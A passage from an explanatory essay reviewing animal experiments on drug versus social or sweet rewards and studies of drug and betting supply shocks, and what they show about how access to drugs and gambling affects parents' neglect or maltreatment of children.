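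The other feature is the scarcity of choices. Kearns points out that rats in the heroin experiments could make only about 15 choices in a session, so each dose meant giving up a meeting with another rat. He compares this with an experiment in which baboons chose between food and heroin all day. With two minutes between choices, the baboons took about 80 of each. When the gap grew to 12 minutes, they cut their heroin sharply and their food only a little. Rats with more choices might likewise have taken both heroin and social contact. A parent's time in the evening is also limited, but a parent can use a drug while the child is at school without having to choose between them.

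### Sweet water and the delay before cocaine acts

Rats also give up drugs for non-social rewards. Kuhn, Kalivas and Bobadilla (2019), in *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*, cite the finding that 94 per cent of rats preferred saccharin-sweetened water to cocaine. In an experiment in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, 24 rats had come to prefer a cocaine lever to a second lever that gave them nothing. When the second lever began to deliver saccharin, the rats quickly reversed their preference.

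A rat with no alternative will work hard for cocaine, but part of that effort comes from the drug's stimulant effect. Experimenters often measure a reward's value by increasing the work required to get it until the rat gives up. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* added a ten-minute wait after each reward, long enough for the stimulant effect to wear off. The most work the rats would do for cocaine then fell to about what they would do for sweet water.

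Canchy, Girardeau and colleagues (2021), in *Pharmacokinetics trumps pharmacodynamics during cocaine choice*, found that cocaine was less accessible to the rats than it seemed, so their preference for sweet water may not show resistance to an easy reward. Intravenous cocaine takes tens of seconds to affect dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, while sweet water acts much sooner. When the experimenters added the same increasingly long delay to both rewards, the rats shifted to cocaine. Hyperbolic discounting predicts this shift, because a difference of a few seconds matters less when both rewards are already delayed.

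So part of the rats' apparent resistance came from a delay that earlier experimenters had not taken into account. The same could be true when the alternative to the drug is company, since delaying both rewards also divided the rats in the 2021 cocaine study. Requiring one press for each reward makes the effort equal, but access is equal only if the rewards also take effect equally fast.

Habit may explain another part. Kearns describes experiments by Vandaele and colleagues on rats that had learned to choose saccharin over cocaine. The rats kept choosing saccharin even after the experimenters made it less appealing, either by letting them have their fill of it or by pairing it with illness. In a similar experiment with water, rats that already had free water still pressed a lever for more and often did not drink it. Yet they took cocaine when it was the only option.

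These rats behaved a little like the father who does not think about his phone while crossing a road with his child. They seemed not to consider cocaine whenever the other lever was there. Such a habit could protect a child even on evenings when the child gives a parent nothing in return. But it led the rats to choose water they did not want, so it is a poor model of concern for another's welfare. Kearns adds that the procedure may encourage habits, because the levers appear only from time to time.

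### Alcohol, and prices that reverse a choice

Rats do not choose company over every drug. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, Augier, Schwabl and colleagues (2022) offered 32 male rats a choice between 20 per cent alcohol and a short meeting with a cagemate. The rats chose alcohol 55 per cent of the time in the first session and 80 per cent by the sixth. Twenty-eight rats preferred alcohol, two preferred the cagemate and two were indifferent.

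A second group of 32 could meet an unfamiliar rat instead. Half lived alone for at least two weeks before the test, and when company was the only reward, these rats pressed for it about 31 times a session, compared with 14 for rats living in groups. But both halves chose alcohol over company about 96 per cent of the time. Isolation made the rats want company more but didn't change what they chose, presumably because they preferred alcohol so strongly.

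The experimenters then increased the number of presses required for alcohol and kept company at two presses. The rats did not clearly cut back on alcohol until it required 20 presses. The isolated rats became indifferent between alcohol and company when alcohol required 28 presses, 14 times as many as company. The group-housed rats still chose alcohol at 32 presses, although they completed fewer trials.

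Kearns reviews an experiment by Marchant and colleagues with a similar result. When each reward required one press, rats chose alcohol over company about 80 per cent of the time. When alcohol required 24 presses, they chose the two rewards equally often, but about 95 per cent of their presses were then for alcohol. A parent who responded like this would spend more evenings with the child but also far more of the family's money on drink. A higher price in money can therefore reduce displacement and still harm the child by making the family poorer.

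It is not clear why alcohol differs from heroin, methamphetamine and cocaine. The rats in the 2018 study were Sprague-Dawleys, a different strain from Augier's, and had longer meetings with other rats. Augier and colleagues suspect that alcohol interacts with social reward in a particular way. They had earlier found that only about 15 per cent of Wistar rats choose alcohol over saccharin, so most can turn alcohol down for something they like enough. A short meeting with another rat may be a weak reward for them.

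Rats can also switch to a drug that they usually refuse when the alternative requires more presses. In an experiment by Schwartz and colleagues, which Kearns describes, rats chose saccharin over heroin on about 70 per cent of trials when each required one press. When saccharin required 32 presses, they chose heroin on about 70 per cent of trials. The rats' behaviour when only one of the two was available nearly predicts the second figure. They took about 14 doses of heroin at one press each and about 6 saccharin rewards at 32 presses each, so heroin made up about 70 per cent of the total. In this case, access and the strength of the rats' demand were enough to explain the choice.

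Rats' choices also depend on what they can get later. Kearns reports that rats chose cocaine or heroin more often if they could have saccharin after the session, as if they could wait for the saccharin. Access to the drug after the session did not make them put off taking it in the same way. A parent might similarly put off caring for a child who will still be there in the morning, in which case the security of the relationship would make neglect easier.

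### The same access with a changed brain

To find out whether anything besides access decides the choice, an experimenter has to keep access equal and change the animal. Pereira and Morrell (2020), in *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli*, did this with rats that had just had their first litter. On each of four days, a mother spent an hour in one chamber with her eight pups, and later half an hour in a different-looking chamber after an injection of cocaine. The next day she could move freely for an hour between the two chambers and a neutral one in the middle. None of the chambers held pups or cocaine, so this test, called conditioned place preference, measured which place had become more attractive.

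Pereira and Morrell used a dose of 1 milligram of cocaine per kilogram of body weight. They chose this dose because it would lead some mothers to prefer the pup chamber and a similar number to prefer the cocaine chamber, so a shift in either direction would show. Five minutes before the test, they temporarily switched off one small area of the prefrontal cortex by injecting a local anaesthetic into it.

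With the infralimbic cortex switched off, seven of nine mothers preferred the cocaine chamber and none preferred the pup chamber. With the neighbouring prelimbic cortex switched off, five of seven preferred the pup chamber and none preferred the cocaine chamber. Switching off a third area, the anterior cingulate, made no difference. All the mothers had had the same training and could enter either chamber equally easily, so access cannot explain why they chose differently. Cocaine still affected the mothers that preferred the pup chamber, making them increasingly active over the four days, as it did the others.

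Other mothers were tested without a competing reward, after learning to associate one chamber with their pups and the other with nothing in particular. They still preferred the pup chamber when their infralimbic cortex was switched off, although mothers in the first experiment with the same region switched off had not put pups ahead of cocaine. If this is right, how much an animal values its young is partly separate from how much priority it gives them. The worked example in the previous section treats the two as one number.

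A test in the home cage makes this reading less certain. The experimenters scattered each mother's eight pups away from the nest. Of the seven mothers with the infralimbic cortex switched off, three retrieved no pups and the other four retrieved at most three. They spent most of their time eating, drinking or resting. The seven mothers given only salt water in the same area retrieved every pup. No cocaine was present, so the impaired mothers neglected their pups either for ordinary rewards or perhaps because they could no longer organise the care.

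The choice test also differs greatly from drug use or neglect. The mothers never gave themselves cocaine, and Kuhn and colleagues list the lack of animal-driven behaviour among the limits of place preference. The time mothers spent in an empty chamber did the pups little harm, and every mother was nursing her litter within an hour of returning to it. Because Pereira and Morrell chose a dose that would divide the mothers' preferences, the experiment cannot show how many would prefer their pups to a larger dose. The contrast between the two groups is still striking for such small numbers.

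In *Social odor choice buffers drug craving*, Papastrat reports a similar reversal in rats without litters. Rats with a normal sense of smell preferred company to cocaine, but those whose olfactory bulbs, which process smells, had been surgically removed preferred cocaine. The operation made the rats less interested in company but did not affect how much food or cocaine they took. Weakening the social reward reversed the choice both in this experiment and in the one on mothers that preferred a male after limited time with their litter.

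### Company before the drug is in reach

In the choice experiments, company and the drug compete at the moment of pressing. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, found that company can also weaken drug seeking in advance. They taught male rats to poke their noses into a hole for cocaine, withheld the drug until the poking declined, and then left the rats in their home cages for four weeks. Just before a relapse test, some rats spent 30 minutes with two young rats and others spent the time alone. When the cues for cocaine returned, the rats that had been given company poked significantly less. Toy rats and anaesthetised rats did not have this effect. A parallel experiment with heroin gave the same result.

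Zheng and colleagues also tracked 380 dopamine neurons in the rats' midbrains. Of these, 84 responded only to cocaine seeking, 65 only to contact with another rat, and 34 to both. That overlap is close to the 31 or so neurons expected if the two responses were unrelated. But neurons that responded more strongly to contact tended to respond less to cocaine seeking (r = −0.48), and further experiments indicated that the two groups inhibit each other. Activating a pathway that feeds mainly into the neurons that respond to contact reduced drug seeking, much as contact with another rat had.

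The discounting model has no term for what an animal was doing half an hour before it encountered the drug. If people are similar, a mother who has just spent the afternoon playing with her child may be less drawn to a drug than she would be after a day apart, even if the dealer is equally close. The rats in this study never had to choose between the drug and company, and the young rats were not their offspring, so the study is only indirect evidence about care.

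### Electrodes in rats and people

An electrode like those in Olds and Milner's rats gives an animal easier access to reward than any drug, because the current acts on the brain at once. In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave hungry rats a short daily session that was their only chance to eat. One lever delivered food and another delivered stimulation. Some rats kept pressing for stimulation while they starved.

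The baboons that had to ration their choices gave up heroin and kept eating, but the starving rats gave up food for brain stimulation, even though animals don't have to learn hunger. If stimulation can overcome hunger, it could presumably overcome a learned attachment as well. But the rats could eat only during a short session. A rat that could eat at any hour might press for stimulation just as eagerly and still get enough food. The experiment shows what can happen when one reward is almost immediate and effortless and there is little time to get the other. Slot machines and most drugs are much slower and cost more.

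One human case comes close to these conditions. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had a stimulating electrode implanted in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. According to the passage in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants*, she soon noticed that it also gave her erotic sensations, which were strongest when she ran it continuously at 75 per cent of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength. At the worst times she used it all day and neglected her hygiene and her family commitments. She developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She kept using it despite several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat.

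Her neglect may not have been displacement. Portenoy found that stimulation weakened the left side of her body, dulled feeling there and impaired her verbal abilities. Over two years of compulsive use, she also had frequent attacks of anxiety and periods of almost complete inactivity. She may have put the stimulator before her family at first and later become unable to do much for them, as can happen with a sedating drug. "Family commitments" is also vague and could mean anything from caring for a dependent child to attending a family meal.

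If the account is accurate, this case shows that a person can neglect her family for a reward she can get just by turning a dial. It does not show how often this happens, because doctors are more likely to publish a surprising case than one in which the patient used the stimulator only for pain. It also cannot separate the effect of access from the effect of her illness or temperament. Researchers would need to compare many patients who had similar electrodes and equal control over them to do that.

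Other patients have stimulated themselves repeatedly. Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who liked the "morphine like" sensation he got from switching his implant on and off. In the 1960s the psychiatrist Robert Heath studied two patients who could stimulate their own brains, and concluded in *ELECTRICAL SELF-STIMULATION OF THE BRAIN IN MAN* that people will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. A person's rate of pressing is therefore a poor measure of how rewarding the stimulation feels.

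Portenoy's patient sometimes begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, and each time she soon demanded it back. Hyperbolic discounting predicts such reversals, which are hard to reconcile with the theory of rational addiction. At least when she asked for limits, she did not trust herself to leave the stimulator alone while it was within reach.

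## What happened to children when drugs became harder or easier to get

For families, the closest equivalent to the animal experiments is a supply shock, in which a law or a company's decision changes the price or availability of a drug for millions of people at once. Supply shocks are informative because they change access to the drug without first changing the parents. For example, a law that requires chemical wholesalers to keep records can make a drug scarce, but it wouldn't lead a mother to decide to take better care of her child. If her child's care improves after the drug becomes scarce, the shortage is the more likely cause.

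Researchers learn about the children mostly from child protection agencies. These agencies record allegations of abuse or neglect, which ones investigators substantiate, and which children they remove to foster care. The records miss any harm that no one reports, and they don't show what parents felt. A drug shortage holds parents' care fixed only in the sense that it affects devoted and indifferent parents alike.

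### Two shortages of methamphetamine

Cunningham and Finlay, in *Parental Substance Use and Foster Care*, studied two disruptions to the methamphetamine supply in the United States. Makers of methamphetamine need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are active ingredients in common cold medicines. A 1988 law controlled bulk sales of both chemicals but exempted tablets, so traffickers bought tablets. In August 1995 the federal government extended the controls to products whose only active ingredient was ephedrine. The price of a pure gram of methamphetamine quadrupled, then returned to its old level after about six months as traffickers switched to pseudoephedrine. When controls on pseudoephedrine took effect in late 1997, the price doubled and stayed above its trend for about 12 months. Heroin and cocaine prices did not move in the same way.

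In the five states with complete records, removals to foster care dropped from over 8,000 a month to about 5,500 after the 1995 limits. They dropped again, to under 6,000, after the 1997 limits.

Comparing places with more and less methamphetamine use would not show whether the drug caused the removals. A recession could increase both drug use and neglect, and a parent might start using the drug after losing a child. Cunningham and Finlay therefore used an instrumental variable, which changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Their instrument was how far the price of methamphetamine rose above its trend during the two shortages. They estimated how much use fell when the price rose, then tested whether foster care entries followed these price-driven changes in use, ignoring changes with other causes.

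In the simple comparison, a 1 per cent rise in methamphetamine use went with a rise of only 0.01 per cent in foster care entries. With the instrument, the figure was 1.54 per cent for all entries, 1.03 per cent for entries because of neglect and 1.49 per cent for entries because of physical abuse. A price rise of one standard deviation reduced use by 4.1 per cent, which implies about 6 per cent fewer entries overall, 4 per cent fewer for neglect and 6 per cent fewer for abuse.

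No one counted methamphetamine users month by month, so Cunningham and Finlay estimated use from the number of people who entered treatment voluntarily. This works only if the share of users who enter treatment stays steady. If a shortage drives some users to seek help, admissions could rise while use falls. The study covers only white families because Black people made up 3 per cent of methamphetamine patients. Its results may not apply to other families.

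The size of the effect depends heavily on the 1995 shortage, when only 14 states were reporting foster care data. When Cunningham and Finlay used only data from 1997 to 1999, the elasticity fell from 1.54 to 0.25 for all entries and to 0.03 for neglect, which is indistinguishable from zero. A different statistical model, which kept the months with no cases, gave 0.41 for all entries and 0.26 for neglect. They suggest that users had learned from the first shortage that high prices would not last. That could explain why users might respond less to price, but the estimate that fell was the effect of drug use on foster care.

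The estimated effect on foster care depends heavily on the elasticity used. Between December 1995 and February 1998, as traffickers got round the first limits, treatment admissions rose by 25.6 per cent. Cunningham and Finlay calculate that this put 2,257 more children into foster care in the states they studied. With an elasticity of 0.25, the same calculation gives about 370. The evidence that methamphetamine use increases removals is fairly good, but the evidence on neglect in particular comes largely from one six-month shortage.

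The instrument also measures the effect only for people whose drug use responds to the price. Parents who would use methamphetamine at any price, and those who would never use it, do not affect the estimate. So the elasticity could be above 1 even if most parents behaved exactly as before.

The shortage may have made matters worse for users who did not cut down. When prices peaked in 1995, a parent who kept buying the same amount had to pay four times as much, possibly with money meant for food or rent. Cunningham and Finlay doubt that this was the main effect, since foster care entries fell during both shortages. But the total could have fallen even if some children whose parents did not cut down were harmed.

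### The OxyContin reformulation

In August 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced its opioid painkiller OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush or dissolve. The original pills released their dose slowly, but users could get it all at once by crushing them. The new pills made this quick, intense reward much harder to get, and misuse of OxyContin fell as intended.

Evans, Harris and Kessler (2022), in *The Hazards of Unwinding the Prescription Opioid Epidemic*, found that child maltreatment rose faster after the reformulation in places where opioid prescriptions had been more common. They ranked 438 counties and 48 groups of smaller counties by opioid prescriptions per person between 2006 and 2009. Before the reformulation, maltreatment had followed similar trends in counties with many and few prescriptions. If access were all that mattered, children should have become safer afterwards, especially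 where opioids had been most common.

For each additional standard deviation of earlier prescribing in a county, about 3.7 per cent more children were the subject of an allegation of physical abuse or neglect in 2011–2013, and 9.5 per cent more in 2014–2016. Substantiated cases were 3.3 and 11.1 per cent higher in the same two periods. In the average county with above-median prescribing, this meant about 8 more children per 1,000 with an allegation each year, an increase of over 20 per cent.

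Part of the rise could be due to a change in reporting. Almost all of it came from teachers, doctors, police officers and other professionals, who Evans and colleagues argue are better than relatives and neighbours at recognising maltreatment. They also found that investigators substantiated the same share of allegations as before, and that allegations of sexual abuse, which opioids are less likely to cause, did not rise. Professionals and investigators in the worst-affected counties may have become more alert to drug use, but this would not easily explain why the rise continued for six years.

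#### From pills to heroin

The most likely explanation is that some people who could no longer crush OxyContin switched to heroin. Earlier studies that Evans and colleagues cite found more heroin deaths, hepatitis infections and heroin-related arrests after the reformulation. Heroin markets also grew in places where prescription opioids had been common, so the reformulation may have made heroin easier to get while reducing access to OxyContin.

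Heroin was worse than OxyContin for a user's child. Users reported that heroin withdrawal was far more severe and began within hours, while OxyContin withdrawal took more than a day to begin. Heroin also varied in strength, unlike pills, which contained a known dose. It looked cheaper, but users spent more time and money on getting drugs. A father with a reliable supply of pills might use them after his child was asleep, but a father who needed heroin every few hours might have to leave the child alone or take the child along to a dealer.

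Part of the problem was thus that drugs took more time and money to get, because dependent users may spend time and money that the child needs. Rats similarly kept working for alcohol when it required more presses.

The harm also seemed to depend on the help available. Evans and colleagues found that the rise in maltreatment tended to be smaller, and in some comparisons close to zero, in states that gave pregnant women priority in drug treatment, ran treatment programmes for them, or banned publicly funded programmes from discriminating against them. Allegations also rose less where medical marijuana was legal, but substantiated cases rose about equally whether or not it was legal. These estimates are imprecise, and states with generous treatment may differ in other ways that protect children. Still, the pattern fits the view that the reformulation did most harm where dependent parents had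 no alternative to buying from a dealer.

### More allegations, but the same rate of removal

Suh (2025), in *Child Protection in Response to Public Health Crises*, studied the same reformulation and how the agencies responded. Suh counted only allegations from professionals and measured earlier exposure to opioids by each state's rate of OxyContin misuse and, separately, by each county's prescriptions per person. For each additional standard deviation of exposure, allegations per 10,000 children rose by 6 to 11 per cent in the first three years and by 14 to 23 per cent in the next three.

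Before the reformulation, the agencies made about 66 foster placements per 1,000 allegations, and this rate stayed flat afterward. The number of placements still rose because the number of allegations grew. The flat rate means that agencies did not respond to the greater danger in the average case.

Suh's evidence of greater danger is a rise in the number of children whom investigators left at home and then investigated again within six months. Per 10,000 children, that number rose by 12 to 14 per cent at first and by 37 to 42 per cent later. It also rose relative to the number of allegations, by 8 to 10 per cent in the later period. A second investigation does not prove that anyone harmed the child, but Suh found similar results when counting only substantiated cases or later removals.

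Lower funding may be part of the reason. Federal spending on child welfare fell by 8 per cent per allegation, and spending on foster care administration, which includes caseworkers' salaries, fell by 15 per cent. A shortage of foster homes seems a less likely cause, because agencies did not place a larger share of children in group homes, their usual last resort.

Foster care is therefore a poor measure of how well parents are caring for their children. Evans and colleagues cite findings that only about a third of substantiated cases lead to removal, and that states' rates of reported maltreatment are almost unrelated to their rates of foster care entry. The methamphetamine results rely entirely on foster care records. If caseworkers had less time or money during the shortages, removals could have fallen without any change in parents' behaviour. But this would explain the results only if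 the agencies' difficulties began and ended with the two price rises.

### The dispute over prescription monitoring

Prescription drug monitoring programmes are state databases that record who receives opioids and other controlled drugs. Many were voluntary at first, but states later began to require doctors or pharmacists to check a patient's record before prescribing or supplying these drugs. This made it harder for patients to get pills from several doctors.

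Gihleb, Giuntella and Zhang (2019), in *The Effect of Mandatory Access Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Foster Care*, compared states that adopted prescription drug monitoring programmes at different times. Programmes that required prescribers to check a patient's prescription history reduced removals of children by 10 per cent, while programmes without that requirement had no significant effect. The drop was mainly in first removals and was largest among white children and the children of young caregivers. An earlier version, *The Effects of Mandatory Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Foster Care Admissions* (2018), attributes the drop to fewer cases of neglect and some reduction in physical abuse.

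Evans and colleagues found no such benefit. In the average county, mandatory checks were associated with about 3 more children per 1,000 being the subject of a maltreatment allegation each year, an 8 per cent increase that was not statistically significant. Counting only reports from professionals, the increase was about 4 children per 1,000, or 20 per cent, and was significant. By contrast, a study in *The Journal of Pediatrics* found less neglect and physical abuse after states introduced monitoring, according to Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Child Maltreatment Incidents Are Curtailed by Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs*.

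Suh proposes that maltreatment can rise without a matching rise in removals because agencies fail to respond to the growing danger. This could explain flat removals alongside more allegations, but Gihleb and colleagues found that removals fell. Suh's evidence also comes from the reformulation, which may have had different effects from monitoring.

Timing is another possible explanation. A doctor who checks the database may refuse pills to someone already dependent, and may also avoid starting a new patient on a long course. Refusing pills can harm children at once, while the benefit of starting fewer patients on long courses takes years to appear. Evans and colleagues note that the fall in removals began only after two years. The fall was concentrated among children who had not been in foster care before, which also fits prevention. Neither study followed individual parents, so this explanation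 remains a guess.

#### How parents spent their time

*Teach your children, well* (Gardner and Osei, 2025) used diaries from a national survey, rather than agency records, to compare how parents spent their day before and after states gave all authorised users access to the monitoring database. After the change, parents spent about 6 more minutes a day on active childcare, such as playing with a child or helping with homework, and about 12 more minutes doing other things with a child present.

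These averages include parents who never took opioids. In an earlier survey, 13.5 per cent of parents had misused prescription opioids. If the whole effect came from that share of parents, it would be about 45 minutes of active care and 90 minutes of other time for each of them. The diaries did not record opioid use, so no one can check whether the extra time came from these parents.

Disabled parents, who are more likely to need opioids for pain, spent about two hours less a day on active care after monitoring began. Gardner and Osei suggest that pain or withdrawal may have made demanding tasks harder, and that such differences between groups could explain why some studies find benefits and others find harm. A decline is plausible, but not one this large. Most of it was in help with homework, which supposedly fell by nearly three hours a day, although parents in the survey averaged only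 about five minutes a day on all school-related care. Disabled parents were 3 per cent of the sample, so a few unusual diaries could have greatly affected the estimate.

The diary results also differ from those of Gihleb and colleagues on which programmes work. Mandatory checks had little effect on parents' time. Wider access to the database increased it, but only in states where patients could legally use medical marijuana, which again suggests that restriction works better when people have an alternative.

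### When OxyContin became easier to get

The opposite shock came in 1996, when Purdue launched OxyContin. At the time, five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to prescribe strong opioids on special triplicate forms, which let the state monitor prescriptions. Purdue found in its market research that doctors disliked the forms, so it marketed OxyContin less in those states. Drug deaths had followed similar trends in these five states and the rest before 1996, but afterwards they rose much faster in the states without the forms.

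Buckles, Evans and Lieber (2022), in *The Drug Crisis and the Living Arrangements of Children*, used this difference as an instrument. They measured a child's exposure to the drug crisis by the number of drug deaths among adults of the parents' age in the child's state since the child was born. They estimate that if drug use had stayed at its 1996 level, 1.5 million fewer children aged 16 or under would have been living away from a parent in 2015. About 270,000 of them were living away from both parents. The crisis also moved about 941,000 children into households headed by someone other than a parent, often a grandparent. They found no clear effect on foster care, but the survey they used misses about half of foster children.

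Few of the parents who later became dependent on OxyContin would have chosen their state because of its prescription forms, so the result is good evidence that easier access separated many children from parents who would otherwise have stayed with them. But separation is different from neglect, since a parent may have died, gone to prison or entered treatment. Some parents may have asked a grandmother to take the child because they knew they could not look after the child properly, which would be a sign that they still cared.

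### Beer taxes and child abuse

Alcohol differs from OxyContin and methamphetamine because it is legal and most drinkers are not dependent. In a 2000 study that Cunningham and Finlay describe, the economists Sara Markowitz and Michael Grossman compared American families' answers about violence at home with state beer taxes. The elasticity of child abuse with respect to the tax was −0.23, so a 10 per cent increase in the tax went with about 2.3 per cent less abuse. Because the tax is only part of the price, such an increase would have raised the price by less than 10 per cent.

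This design is weaker than a sudden shortage because the survey had only two waves, and states that raise beer taxes may also be doing other things to protect children. Cocaine prices also seemed at first to affect child abuse in the same study, but that result did not hold up once Markowitz and Grossman allowed for lasting differences between states. In 2014 Markowitz and other colleagues found no effect of higher alcohol prices on foster care admissions, according to Evans and colleagues. The two alcohol findings are compatible, because less drinking by parents may reduce violence against children that no agency knew about. Neither shows whether higher prices make parents less likely to leave children alone while they drink.

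### Why the timing of a restriction matters

The methamphetamine limits seem to have protected children, while the OxyContin reformulation seems to have harmed them. Methamphetamine users were already buying from illegal dealers, so the shortages did not push them out of a legal market. Many OxyContin users had a steady supply of a standard dose and lost it permanently. Heroin could replace OxyContin because both are opioids, but there is less evidence that methamphetamine users switched to another drug. When Cunningham and Finlay controlled for treatment admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana, their estimates barely changed. The two research teams also measured different outcomes, so dependence and substitution may not fully explain the difference.

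Restricting a drug before people become dependent on it can keep it from becoming such a valuable competing reward. The best evidence for this is the lower death rates in states with triplicate prescription forms. The drop in first removals of children under mandatory prescription monitoring is consistent with it. In Redish's model, each use of the drug adds to its value, which also implies that early restriction would keep that value lower.

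Once a parent is dependent on a drug, restricting it may only change which drug the parent uses. In the earlier example, care was worth 33.3 to the parent at the moment of choosing and the drug was worth 40. Suppose that drug is OxyContin and the parent can no longer misuse it, but can find heroin in two hours. If heroin is worth 60 when used, then at the same discount rate it is worth 60 / (1 + 0.2 × 2), or 42.9, at the moment of choosing. That is still more than care, so the parent chooses heroin, and the child also loses two hours of the parent's time to the search.

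Offering a safer substitute at the same time also changes the parent's choice. Buprenorphine, an opioid medicine that doctors use to treat addiction, has little intoxicating effect and causes much milder withdrawal than heroin. A parent who takes it can still look after a child, so its value adds to the value of care. In the example, buprenorphine would need to be worth only about 10 to the parent for buprenorphine and care together to outweigh heroin. Medical marijuana might work similarly for some people in pain, although it can also leave a parent too intoxicated to care for a child.

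In these examples, all neglect comes from displacement, but the real data also include neglect caused by incapacity and by stress or lack of money. The table shows how well each kind of evidence can distinguish these causes.

| Change in access | What researchers measured | What it shows about the route |
|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine limits | Foster care entries, by recorded reason | Separates neglect from abuse, but not displacement from incapacity |
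| OxyContin reformulation | Allegations, substantiated cases and repeat investigations | Cannot separate the three routes |
| Mandatory monitoring | Removals and allegations | Separates some neglect from abuse, but not the causes of neglect |
| Wider access to monitoring databases | Parents' time with children | Comes closest to displacement, but without data on opioid use |
| OxyContin marketing | Where children lived | Cannot separate the three routes from death, prison or a protective move |
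| Beer taxes | Violence towards children | Probably reflects intoxication or stress more than displacement |

In the main estimates for the methamphetamine shortages, entries for physical abuse responded at least as strongly as entries for neglect. Hitting a child is not a choice of the drug over the child in the same way as leaving the child alone to buy it. Methamphetamine can impair judgement and make users aggressive, so part of the improvement during the shortages probably came from fewer parents being under its influence.

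The time diaries could in principle show directly whether drug use displaces time with children, because an hour spent getting or using a drug is often an hour away from the child. After monitoring began, however, parents recorded slightly more time on tobacco and drugs and more time with their children. The diaries do not record which drugs parents used, and the time spent on them had already moved off its trend before the programmes started. Diaries that also recorded the drug and who was looking after the child at the time would show whether parents were giving up time with their children to use it.

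## Casinos, betting apps and phones within reach of parents

Slot machines, betting apps and phones don't intoxicate people, so a parent who neglects a child for them is usually still able to give care. But betting may also increase drinking. The Manhattan Institute's *A Bad Bet* cites an estimate that legal online betting raised alcohol consumption by 19 per cent. Sports betting is especially useful for studying the effect of access because the same reward moved from distant venues to people's phones within a few years, on different dates in different American states.

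### From a trip to Nevada to the phone

*Sensible sports betting* (Sasaki, Cohen and Rose-Berman, 2026) reports that in 2017 most Americans who wanted to bet on a game had to find an illegal bookmaker, use an offshore website or travel to Nevada. In May 2018 the Supreme Court struck down the federal ban and left the decision to the states, most of which legalised betting. According to Harvard Gazette's *Sports betting worries grow as wagers skyrocket* (2026), Americans wagered $4.9 billion on sports in 2017 and $121.1 billion in 2023, 94 per cent of it online.

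In *Sports Betting Across Borders*, Goss and Mangrum (2026) used the different dates to estimate how much of the growth came from legalisation. They found that legalisation raised spending at sportsbooks, the companies that take the bets, about tenfold, and raised the share of people who deposited money with one in a given quarter by 3.1 percentage points. Some of these people may previously have used illegal bookmakers, whose takings are hard to observe, so the tenfold figure probably overstates the growth in betting as a whole.

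Their best evidence on access comes from places where betting stayed illegal. Betting apps check the phone's location, so people there have to cross into a legal state for every session. In counties within 15 miles of a legal state, the rise in spending was about 14 per cent of the rise in the legal states. It shrank with distance, much as demand falls with price, and was roughly zero by 60 miles. Having to make a short drive seems to have prevented most of the betting that would otherwise have happened, although more local advertising in legal states may explain part of the difference.

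Even so, most people with a legal sportsbook on their phone did not become regular customers. Capita's *Quarterly insights from America's families a closer look at sports betting* reports a survey in which 35 per cent of fathers and 10 per cent of mothers had placed a bet in the past 12 months. Many may have bet once on a big game.

Marquette University Law School's *What the Research Shows about Mobile Sports Betting* (2025) describes a study by Brett Hollenbeck and colleagues, who found that average credit scores fell three times as much where people could legally bet online as where they could legally bet only in person. The odds and games were much the same in both cases, so the greater harm probably came from the ease of betting online.

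### What the household loses

A parent can bet from the sofa without leaving the child, but any losses still reduce the family's money. Goss and Mangrum found that in states where betting was legal, the share of people at least 90 days behind on a debt rose by 0.31 percentage points, from 10.71 per cent. If the whole increase came from the 3.1 per cent of people who took up betting, their risk of falling that far behind rose by about 10 percentage points.

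That calculation may be too simple. In the border counties, betting rose about 15 per cent as much as in legal states, but late debts rose 58 per cent as much. People who will drive to another state to bet may be heavier gamblers than those who start because an app is convenient. Or something besides betting may have pushed up late debts, in which case the 10-point figure is too high.

Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024) followed the bank and card transactions of individual households in *Gambling Away Stability*. For every dollar that households put into online sports betting, they put almost a dollar less into investments. They did not cut back on other gambling or on ordinary spending. Children may still be affected, because the effects were largest in households that were already short of money, where credit card debt rose and overdrafts became more frequent.

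Some of those families seem to have gone without food. In *Wagering the Bread Money*, Guo, Peng and Meyerhoefer (2026) found that fewer households had enough to eat after legalisation, and that the shortfall returned for three to five months during each National Football League (NFL) season. They traced it to financial distress and found little role for mental health or lost work. By their rough estimate, legalisation in nine states left 284,000 more households short of food. Parents in these homes may still be present every evening and as affectionate with their children as before.

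The Blaze's opinion column *The myth of the online gambling epidemic* relays objections to the research on savings from two critics named Walker and Evans. They argue that the study counted unsettled bets as losses, mixed sports betting with online casino games, and ignored how little most people stake. They point out that the median bettor wagered $750 over 12 months. Baker's data also include many small bettors. The lowest third deposited an average of $1.39 a quarter, according to Marquette University Law School. But betting can seriously harm a few customers even if most bet lightly, so we can learn little from the median about the families at greatest risk.

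### Child protection reports after legalisation

The most direct evidence on children comes from *Sports Betting Legalization's Impact on Child Maltreatment*, by Wilken, an economist at the University of Oregon. Wilken compared child protection records across states that legalised betting at different times. The main result is a 5 to 7 per cent increase in maltreatment, almost all of it from mobile betting.

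Accounts of the study disagree on what increased. The campaign group Stop Predatory Gambling says it was substantiated cases, meaning those that investigators confirmed. The Manhattan Institute says it was reports that agencies accepted for investigation, and adds that Wilken gives no estimate for confirmed victims. The Manhattan Institute's account is more cautious and more specific, so it is safer to treat the result as a rise in investigations.

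The difference matters because most investigations do not confirm maltreatment. In Ohio, investigators identified a victim in about 28 per cent of cases in 2023. The Manhattan Institute calculates that a rise of 5 to 7 per cent would account for 3,462 to 4,757 of that year's 72,709 investigations. If the additional cases had the same rate of confirmed victims as the rest, about 970 to 1,330 of them would have involved one. The rate might have been different, since a caseworker who has read about gambling harm may take a doubtful report more seriously.

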